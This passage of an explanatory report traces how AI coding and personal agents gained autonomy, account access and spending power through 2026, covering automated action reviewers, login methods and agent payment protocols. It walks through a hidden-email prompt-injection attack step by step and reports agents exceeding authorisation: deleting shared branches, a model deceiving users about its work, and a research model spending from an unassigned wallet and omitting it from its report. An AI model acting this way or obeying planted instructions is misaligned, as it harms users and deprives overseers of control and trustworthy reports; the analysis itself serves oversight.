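One test could have held up the release, because Anthropic's policy would have required stronger safeguards first if the assessment had placed the model at Level 3. But that decision would have been about the model's overall danger, and a model that passed could have been given almost any new affordance on the same grounds.

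### From approving to interrupting

How many steps an agent takes without approval also depends on the product that runs it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required approval for every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from that February to study how people handled these prompts as they gained experience.

People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little reason to interrupt,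 to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but an interruption is not necessarily a safety check. In Anthropic's classification, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Users were often steering the work, and an agent can do something irreversible before anyone notices. Anthropic also noted that the data covered one product, used mostly for software, and that experienced users may have been attempting harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

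Data from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's API showed the same pattern. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic used its own model to make these judgments, and the model sometimes detected a human who was not there, so the true figures may be lower. People checked individual actions less on the tasks where an agent had the most decisions to make, partly because approving each step takes more effort as the number of steps grows.

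Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require a human to approve every action an agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. In its view, the important thing was that people could monitor an agent and intervene. Six months later, Anthropic stopped asking most users for these approvals by default.

### Auto mode becomes the default

In auto mode, an automated check reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced it as an optional preview on March 24, 2026, and made it generally available on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 7 the company announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to a software check reported in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*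 (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode worked in its first months. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, went ahead without a check. A second model, called a classifier, checked most other actions against what the user had asked for and blocked any that seemed destructive, hard to reverse or beyond what the user had authorised. After a block, the agent looked for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asked the user how to proceed. A separate check scanned incoming web pages and files for planted instructions.

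Anthropic designed this mainly for an agent that is too eager to help. In one case from its records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a software project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

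Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) begins its case for the new default with how people treated the old one. Users approved 97% of permission prompts for individual actions. Most of these requests were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking.

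### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

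The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that a person had approved and missed only 6 that a person had stopped, so adding human review to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers also became less attentive, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

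The figures deserve some caution because Anthropic sells the product, chose the comparison and published the result. The testers were working on someone else's code, and mistakes had no consequences for them. People protecting their own files might be more careful, although the 97% approval rate gives little reason to expect a large difference. The study also compared the check with a long series of prompts about individual commands, not with an agent that asks only about a few important actions. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention to such questions, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session, so asking less often might not be enough.

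Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is consistent with the trial but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

Auto mode added a check for users who had turned all checks off, but it could be less safe for those who had read every request carefully. Anthropic reported, when it described the system's design, that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. It acknowledged that the switch was "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers, and it still advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

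When auto mode became the default, people who had never chosen a mode, including any who relied on the prompts, moved to it unless they objected. People who had set a different default kept it unless they accepted an invitation to switch. This second group included people whose default skipped checks, who stood to gain most from auto mode.

### Outside tests

Anthropic brought in two outside groups to test the check. One of them, Apollo Research, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks the company had never seen. Across all the attacks, the share the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so these percentages do not measure how often the check fails in ordinary use.

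Trajectory Labs tested resistance to prompt injection with 72 scenarios, running each ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automated reviewer. Much of this difference came from the models themselves. Even with all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had little left to improve. The test excluded the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

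Both groups gave Anthropic knowledge it lacked, especially through attacks it could not prepare for. But Trajectory Labs was commissioned and Apollo was working on a joint pilot, and Anthropic announced both sets of results without saying that either group helped decide whether to change the default.

### OpenAI, Cursor and Google

According to OpenAI's documentation, in early 2026 Codex could read and edit files and run commands inside its working folder without asking, but it asked for approval to reach the network or change files elsewhere. This sandbox had therefore replaced most individual approvals before OpenAI automated any of the rest.

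In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent reviews Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The second agent approved 713 of the remaining 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the rejected cases, so a person had to respond only three times, compared with 720 under manual approval.

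OpenAI's reasons were much like Anthropic's. Frustrated users were giving the agent full access, writing rules that allowed too much, or approving commands they did not understand. OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it and that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions.

Auto-review lets an agent complete a long series of actions outside the sandbox without a person approving any of them. OpenAI's documentation describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate in that the agent gains no new folders or network access. But the agent does become more independent, and a review process that considered only new permissions would miss that change.

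Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, launched its own automated reviewer in June. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the company reports that only about 7% of conversations that use the reviewer involve an interruption, and it describes decisions about autonomy as "more like a dial than a switch". If so, there is no obvious point at which someone has to decide whether to go ahead.

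Google left more of the choice to users. In its tool for building Android apps, the agent asks before doing something new and offers an "Always allow" option, according to Android Developers' *Manage agent permissions*. Agentpedia's *Antigravity auto accept autopilot guide* lists three settings for commands in Antigravity, Google's agent-based coding program: ask first, run freely inside a sandbox, or always proceed, which Google labels "high autonomy, high risk". Some users still wanted fewer prompts. In July 2026, x43 complained on Google's forum in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken* that the agent kept asking, and requested either permanent permission or an automated classifier. Third-party extensions that accept the prompts for users have hundreds of thousands of downloads.

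### Who could refuse the new default?

Anthropic had much more evidence for changing the default in August 2026 than for the computer use release. Its stated standard was that auto mode be at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Because that standard is relative, a system can meet it while still letting through one dangerous command in ten. Anthropic published the standard together with the favourable results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had decided beforehand what result would have kept the prompts in place.

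Customers had some power to refuse the change. Anthropic gave administrators at large organisations extra time to review it, and they can turn auto mode off for everyone they manage. Anthropic also made its own exceptions, which are listed in its *Permission modes*. Organisations using its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode, and so do runs with no person at the keyboard. Anthropic can also disable auto mode from its own servers, so it could reverse the decision quickly if the check began to fail.

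Anthropic published less evidence for the next extension. On October 22 it announced that, from the following week, auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it had used its earlier findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that its published data were specifically for Claude Code. In February it had pointed out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review code before they release it. When an agent sends an email without approval, the user has no such chance to check it first.

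## How did agents come to act inside people's accounts?

To send an email on someone's behalf, an agent needs access to that person's account. It can get this through a limited token, a browser where the person is already logged in, or a stored password. In 2023, plugins reached some accounts through services such as Zapier. From 2025, developers built agents that could log in to ordinary websites and use them much as the account holder would.

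### Tokens, logged-in browsers and passwords

An access token is a string of characters that a service issues to an app so the app can act for a user. To connect an assistant to Gmail, for example, the user logs in on Google's own page, sees which permissions the assistant would get, and approves them. Google then issues a token, which the scaffold attaches to each request. If the token only allows reading email, Google rejects any request to send it. Google can see which app is making each request, and the user can cancel that app's access without changing a password.

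A logged-in browser usually gives much broader access. When a person logs in, the website stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with later requests so that the person does not have to log in again. An agent controlling that browser can do almost anything the person could do on the site. The website receives the usual cookie from the usual computer, so it may have no reliable sign that software is clicking.

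With a stored password, an agent can also start a new session after the old one expires. The website receives a correct username and password, though perhaps from an unfamiliar computer. Some password managers can fill in the login without exposing it to the model. This is safer, because a model that has the password could be tricked into revealing it.

Developers can make their agents identify themselves to websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that the company's remote browser signs each request with a secret key. A website can check the signature against a public key and then admit or block the agent. The label that a browser normally sends is less useful, since AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that requests from OpenAI's agent can carry a generic label resembling Chrome's. Signatures identify only the agents whose developers cooperate, which makes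 those agents the easiest to block.

### From Operator to Dots

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator, its remote-browser agent, with a research tool and access to a terminal. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes two ways the agent could access users' accounts. Connectors let it read sources such as Gmail, for example to summarise an inbox, but not change anything in them. To let the agent act on a website, the user had to take control of the remote browser and log in.

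OpenAI trained the agent to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. Some tasks, such as sending email, required the user to supervise actively in "Watch Mode". The rules on purchases and transfers, like Operator's confirmations but unlike a read-only token, relied on the model's judgment. OpenAI acknowledged that the new tools and larger audience made the product riskier overall than Operator, even with added safeguards. It expected to keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users.

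Over the following months, Perplexity, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered agents that could work in a user's own browser. Users no longer had to log in separately for the agent, because it could use their existing sessions. In its current guidance for the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest using Chrome when an extension can use an existing session. By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses a new website. Some sites also offer ChatGPT their own tools, such as one for updating a shopping cart, which act in the user's signed-in session. OpenAI warns that these tools bring new risks of data theft and prompt injection.

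OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread in early 2026. As with AutoGPT, people could install it and connect it to their own accounts without a company approving the combination. OpenAI now runs persistent agents of this kind internally and lists sandboxing, automated review, an identity for the agent and monitoring among its controls. Someone who installs such an agent at home would have to set up comparable protections themselves.

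Connected apps also moved from reading to acting. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that teams can share and that keep working when nobody is present. According to the-context.pages.dev (2026), OpenAI provided approval steps for sensitive actions such as sending an email, editing a spreadsheet or adding a calendar event. For these actions, an approval prompt replaced the read-only limit on the 2025 connectors.

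OpenAI set stricter limits that summer, when it gave ChatGPT a new remote browser. At launch, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the browser worked only on public pages. The browser could not accept credentials, sign in or complete payments, and it stopped if a task required any of these.

The limit was gone by late August, when Notebookcheck described how the browser could use signed-in accounts. In the later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user enters a password in a secure form that hides it from the model, after a second model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The agent can then reuse the signed-in session in future tasks until the session expires. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in either version and mentioned no test that the browser had passed in between.

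Dots followed on September 29 as agents that keep working after the user closes the chat, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that Dots could connect to more than 4,000 apps and would ask for approval before sensitive actions. Subscribers on some of the more expensive plans got them first. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that let users decide what a Dot may do on its own, and a separate check before it acts.

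On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and to more of Europe. The same day, it let Dots sign in to supported websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a user approves the login once and the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires. Expanding the audience and the agent's access together would make it harder to tell which change had caused a new problem.

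The rules for OpenAI's own products did not loosen steadily:

| Action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Cloud browser at launch, summer 2026 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | The user takes over the browser and logs in | Unavailable | The user approves a saved login |
| Making a purchase | The agent asks first | Unavailable | The agent asks before paying |
| Transferring money from a bank | The agent refuses | Unavailable | The user takes over and does it |

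Meta's Muse, which Mark Zuckerberg was promoting heavily in late September, is a consumer agent that is free to use. Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. This gives Meta a reason to make transactions easy to complete, and users might abandon a transaction when asked to confirm it.

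According to the same summary, Casey Newton of Platformer tested a Dot, which declined a radio request that clashed with an appointment and drafted an email to a lawyer. Newton was impressed, but warned that people were placing enormous trust in any platform that could reach their messages and bank details. The day before Dots launched, OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. The company reassured reporters that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which it considered much better aligned. OpenAI thus rejected one model but went ahead with an always-on product that would give another model access to people's accounts.

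### How a planted email can use someone's account

Access to an inbox is particularly risky because anyone who knows the address can put text in it. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), written by the maker of a tool that connects AI assistants to email, compares the inbox to a dialogue box that strangers can write into. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's messages and reply to any about meetings. One message appears to confirm a meeting on Thursday, but also contains text in white on a white background telling the agent to forward the latest bank statement to another address. The attack could then proceed as follows:

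1. The scaffold retrieves the message and adds its full text, including the hidden part, to the prompt.
2. The model now has the user's request and the stranger's instruction in the same stretch of text. It has to work out that only the first has any authority.
3. If the model gets this wrong, it outputs a tool call that searches the mailbox for the statement.
4. The scaffold carries out the search with the user's token, so the mail service sees a permitted request from an approved app.
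5. The model outputs another tool call, and the scaffold forwards the statement to the attacker.

In a chatbot without tools, the same hidden text could distort the summary, but the program could not search the mailbox or send anything. A read-only token would block the attack's last step, although an agent with a browser might still find another way to send the data. An approval prompt could also stop the attack if the user noticed the unfamiliar address. Considus prefers to remove dangerous tools, and its software refuses to send to some recipients, depending on where the agent saw their addresses.

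Published attack rates vary greatly with the agent and the setting. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) reported that at a security conference in August 2026, the firm Tenet planted an instruction in a company's security logs, and one leading coding agent followed it in nine of ten attempts. Few or no attacks succeeded in Trajectory Labs' coding scenarios. Neither result measures how often a personal agent would obey a malicious email.

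Even a low success rate can matter, because sending email costs almost nothing. If each message had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 messages would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, since a model that resists one message will probably resist similar ones, and a monitoring system might detect the repetition.

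OpenAI concedes that its defences reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. In June 2026 it introduced an optional Lockdown Mode with stronger protection. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes it as a feature for the small set of users who might need it. OpenAI also advised ChatGPT agent users to avoid vague prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything."

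A broad request like this gives the agent more freedom to treat whatever it reads as part of the job. Dots are designed to have that freedom, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises them as assistants that find ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a Dot notices that a recently bought television has become $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The approval covers the refund request, but the Dot has already read the user's information and the shop's page by then.

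### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most determined objections came from companies whose websites the agents were using. Amazon's public dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent began in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon won a court order in March 2026 temporarily barring the agent from its platform.

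The case depended on whether the visitor is the person or the software when an assistant browses a website for someone, a question raised in PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026). US computer-hacking laws restrict unauthorised access to other people's computers. If Perplexity was the visitor, Amazon could argue that it had entered without permission. If the customer was, Perplexity had only supplied the software that the customer used to access an account.

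On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The court held that it is the user who accesses Amazon's site (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). It therefore thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its claim that Perplexity's tool had illegally "accessed" its servers (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The judges also said a ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

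Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Rijo concludes that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. This may go too far, because the court was deciding on a temporary order and predicting how the hacking claims would turn out. Websites can still restrict agents in their terms of use and try to block them technically. But the ruling makes it harder to treat an agent's developer as an intruder when a customer has invited the agent in. These laws were not written to address whether the agent was reliable enough to have the customer's login.

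### Banks and unvetted agents

Banks had a stronger reason to worry, because a mistake in an account could cost a customer a lot of money. On October 22, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that large US banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had authorised the agent by giving it a username and password, but most banks had not authorised it and require people to log in themselves.

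Mills' sources also described agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed a particular action. An unexpected transfer might come from an unusual request, an agent's mistake or a planted instruction. The sources were also anonymous. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", which does not rule out agents that customers had invited.

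Morgan Stanley nevertheless began blocking outside agents, according to Mills, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. Banks were also rewriting their terms of service. Most had authorised read-only access or were moving towards it, as they already did for budgeting apps such as Quicken. Read-only access would let an agent see a balance but not move money. Several executives told Mills that customers will want agents and that the industry needs some middle ground.

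### Who could refuse a login?

OpenAI stated several limits before it relaxed them, including the ban on logins in its new browser. It did not say what evidence would justify lifting that ban, and it replaced the rule on a help page that it regularly updates. A customer who reads the page today would see the current rule but not that OpenAI recently had a stricter one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. The launch announcement also describes protections for people's accounts, but it gives no comparable threshold, such as a level of prompt injection or error at which OpenAI would have kept the agent from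 logging in to them.

Many parties could refuse access in particular cases. OpenAI could keep logins out of a product, a user could decline to sign in, and a bank could block the agent. None of them was deciding whether agents in general should have access to accounts. The Ninth Circuit came closest to being an outside body that could refuse access and had to give reasons, but it was reviewing one company's agent on one website, months after customers had started using the agent.

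Crossing the threshold without approval also affected companies unevenly. Amazon could afford to sue, and a large bank can pay for systems that detect agents. Smaller websites have to rely on agents to identify themselves or on terms of use they may be unable to enforce, because an agent in a customer's own browser can look just like the customer.

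## When did agents start spending money?

By mid-2025, OpenAI's agents could reach a checkout page through a user's logged-in shopping account, but they were required to ask before buying. That year, payment companies and AI developers began building payment methods for agents. Some of these methods let an agent pay without asking anyone at the moment of purchase.

### Three degrees of spending

In the most limited form of agent spending, an agent prepares a purchase and a person confirms it. On September 29, 2025, when more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced Instant Checkout, which let US users buy single items from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation. The user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. ChatGPT then sent the order to the merchant, which could accept or decline it. The payment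 token worked only for the amount and merchant the user had approved.

At the next level, a person sets a budget for a task and the agent spends within it without asking again. Mastercard (2026) announced such a service, Agent Pay for Machines, in June 2026. In its example, someone opening a flower shop asks an agent to build the shop's website within a set budget, and the agent buys a domain name, hosting and images from different companies.

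At the highest degree, the agent has its own card or wallet. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported in August that Mercury, a finance platform for businesses, had introduced Agent Cards. A person creates the virtual card and sets its budget and permitted merchants. The agent can then buy things without approval for each transaction, but it cannot raise its own limit, and Mercury automatically declines any purchase outside the rules. Ramp, another business finance company, issues similar cards through Visa.

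These degrees arrived out of order. In May 2025, four months before Instant Checkout, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services from a wallet. Developers could therefore give an agent its own money before ChatGPT users could buy from Etsy in a chat, although few did so at first. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said that customers were already issuing the company's ordinary virtual cards to agents before it launched Agent Cards. The new cards added controls that this practice had lacked.

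### One purchase from start to finish

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, on September 16, 2025. It gives companies a standard way to prove that a user authorised an agent's purchase. The proof consists of "mandates", digital documents with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later tampering. *Agents of Commerce*, an article about the protocol, uses the example of a person who wants a particular model of running shoes as soon as they go on sale. Under the 2026 version of AP2, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

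1. The agent asks the user for terms, such as the highest acceptable price, the size and the colour. The user authorises an open checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and an open payment mandate, which covers the budget and the permitted payment methods. The user can then leave.
2. When the shoes go on sale, the agent and the merchant settle on a specific basket. The merchant receives a closed checkout mandate for that basket and checks it.
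3. A closed payment mandate ties an exact amount to the basket. It goes to the service that holds the user's card details, the card network and the merchant's payment processor, which can check the amount against the budget.
4. The card payment settles like that of any other online order. The protocol also produces receipts, and AP2's specification explains how the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

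A mandate is good evidence that the user set certain terms, but weaker evidence that they wanted a particular purchase, because people forget to specify things. For example, someone who does not mention width could receive shoes that meet every term but do not fit. Confirming the final basket gives the user one more chance to notice the omission.

Google built this difference into AP2's original design. A user who was present signed for the exact items and price, while a separate "intent mandate" covered purchases made in the user's absence. The AP2 roadmap started with card payments and users who were present, so that companies could build and test the system in stages. Google's documentation now includes working samples of purchases with nobody present. Google came close to naming a threshold in advance, but the roadmap only set the order in which features would arrive. A go or no-go decision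 would also need a test whose result could hold a feature back. Google has since handed the standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on secure logins.

Payments through x402 are simpler. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, engineers reserved the web status code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997, but it went unused because card fees made small online payments uneconomic. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, explains how x402 uses the code. A program requests some data or a service, and the server replies with code 402 and a price. The program repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary then verifies the authorisation and records the transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Nearly all the money moves as USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

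No one reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the transfer. Hodge points out that this leaves no place for a confirmation step or a review queue. A developer can still limit losses by keeping little money in the wallet, and companies can combine x402 with AP2's mandates.

### Limits outside the model

Mastercard (2025) took a more controlled approach with the original Agent Pay, announced in April 2025. Agents must register and pass verification before they can pay for a user. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) explains that Mastercard then issues a token that ties the user's card to one agent, a range of merchants and the user's consent, so the agent never holds the card itself.

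Technology companies added similar controls for other kinds of payment. 葉 reported in *AI代理耗費五千萬美元加密貨幣 交易責任歸屬難題浮現* (2026) that in August 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced agent wallets with spending limits and lists of approved merchants. Amazon's cloud business has added budget and time limits, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

Payment systems enforce these limits themselves, so unlike OpenAI's rule about asking before a purchase, the limits should hold even if the model follows a planted instruction. But a spending limit only caps the size of a mistake, so an agent with a $400 budget can still waste all $400 on permitted purchases.

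Some limits also depend on a person refilling the wallet. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* reported that agents on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, could now receive money as well as spend it. An agent that earns money could in principle fund its own work, so its developer would need to limit total spending as well as deposits.

### How much were agents spending by late 2026?

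"What we're witnessing is a bit of a turning point," Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, told Roberts (2026) in *AI agents are shopping like never before*. Lambert attributed the turning point to the sudden popularity of personal agents such as Muse and Dots. A year earlier, he and other industry leaders had expected growth to come from protocols that required some technical skill.

Roberts also described a Mastercard demonstration in which a snack-bar maker gives an agent $400 to create and run a social media campaign. The agent spends the money on images, music, a script and advertising. According to Roberts, the tool uses x402, which can also carry card payments.

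Mastercard has a commercial interest in this growth, and a demonstration does not show how many people use the tool. The best public counts come from blockchains, where anyone can inspect the payments. In October, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the analysis company Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment had fallen from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

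Other counts cover different periods and blockchains:

| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, with the data company Artemis | x402 up to April 2026, without identified test and sham trading | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| A study reported by EconoTimes in October 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge, September 2026 | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |

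Agents make many payments that add up to little money. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) cited a separate estimate of $73 million in agent payments over a year, about 0.0005% of the $14.5 trillion that Visa processes annually.

Even these totals probably overstate what agents spend, because an ordinary script leaves the same trace on a blockchain. Hodge tried to separate agents from scripts. He first removed wallets that paid themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then looked for payers whose average payment was under a dollar and whose prices varied, assuming that an agent shops around while a script keeps paying the same price. At most 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $1.9 million, came from agents by this test. A stricter test, which also required activity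 over several months and other signs of an agent, gave 0.6%.

Hodge acknowledges that his method would miss an agent that repeatedly pays one service. Blockchain counts also leave out card purchases, and many users of personal agents probably shop by card. Lambert could therefore be right about consumers even if most x402 payments come from scripts. The 138 million payments are weak evidence for his claim either way.

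### The crypto wallet case

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported on October 16 that an internal OpenAI research model had spent money from someone else's wallet on June 26. OpenAI had asked the model to update a trading app and run it on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. This required small fees in test tokens, but the model had no funded wallet or permission to spend.

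After the model failed to get free tokens, it found a wallet that already had some and paid the fees from it. Its logs show that it considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no cash value. It finished the task and left the spending out of its report. OpenAI discovered the spending on September 25, when it audited earlier work. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) emphasised gaps in both authorisation and oversight.

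Whoever had funded the wallet bore the loss, which was tiny because test tokens are worth little. OpenAI said it was more concerned that the model had relied on its own view that the spending was harmless, when it needed permission from the wallet's owner. The same reasoning could have led to a larger loss if the model had misjudged what the tokens were worth. OpenAI has since blocked internet connections in similar tests and expanded its monitoring.

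The controls on agent cards and wallets would not have prevented this, because a spending limit applies to the wallet someone gives an agent, and this agent used a different one. It is an example of what Sharkey and colleagues called a reachable capability, because the model reached a means of payment through the internet that no one had granted it.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase?

Payment companies had to address this question because someone has to bear the loss when a customer disputes a payment. Google's AP2 documents list the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment companies as parties that could be liable. They warn that banks may hesitate to approve agents' payments if it is unclear who is liable. The companies therefore had a reason to agree on terms before agents' payments became more common.

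They also had rules to build on. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), by the payment-dispute company Chargeflow, says agents' purchases follow the ordinary rules for cards used remotely. The merchant pays unless it wins the dispute, or unless the purchase went through an authenticated system that shifts liability for fraud to the customer's bank. Visa's rules of October 2026 also assign some responsibility to the cardholder. American Express gave customers more protection by promising to cover mistaken purchases by verified agents, according to tianpan.co.

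These rules work better for fraud than for misunderstandings. If a thief uses a card, the owner clearly did not authorise the purchase, but a customer whose agent buys the wrong thing did authorise the agent. The payment processor Worldpay calls the division of liability largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud (*Agentic commerce liability is still being written*). PayPal says AP2 ties accountability to real-world parties, such as the user, merchant or card issuer, and not to the agent. PayPal's examples leave out the agent's developer, who is often best placed to reduce the agent's errors.

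The framework for blockchain payments is less developed. Visa notes that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents, and the study of Base found that payment totals offer little evidence that sellers delivered anything. x402 had processed more than 100 million payments by August 2026, when 葉 reported that agent payments still lacked a legal framework, insurance products and standards of accountability.

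Card payments can be refused at several points, which helps explain why companies asked how agents should spend rather than whether they should. A bank can decline a payment, a merchant can reject an order and a card network can refuse to register an agent, so a single decision about all agents may have seemed unnecessary. The companies also earn fees when purchases go through, and they already treat some fraud as a cost of business.

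That approach makes sense when an agent buys the wrong pair of shoes. It is less adequate when an agent buys computing power or help from a more capable model, both of which x402 users can already pay for. Dispute rules can get the buyer a refund, but they do not address what the agent does with the computing power or help it bought.

It is unclear whether any financial regulator considered prohibiting agent payments or requiring a licence for them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* covers how to apply existing rules written for human payers, including who is liable under Regulation E, the US rule on errors in electronic transfers, if an agent misinterprets an instruction, and who must verify the customer's identity when an agent starts a payment. Banks are already licensed to handle customers' money, so they could begin accepting agents' payments without needing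 a regulator to approve the agents.

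## How long do agents now run unattended, and did anyone set a limit?

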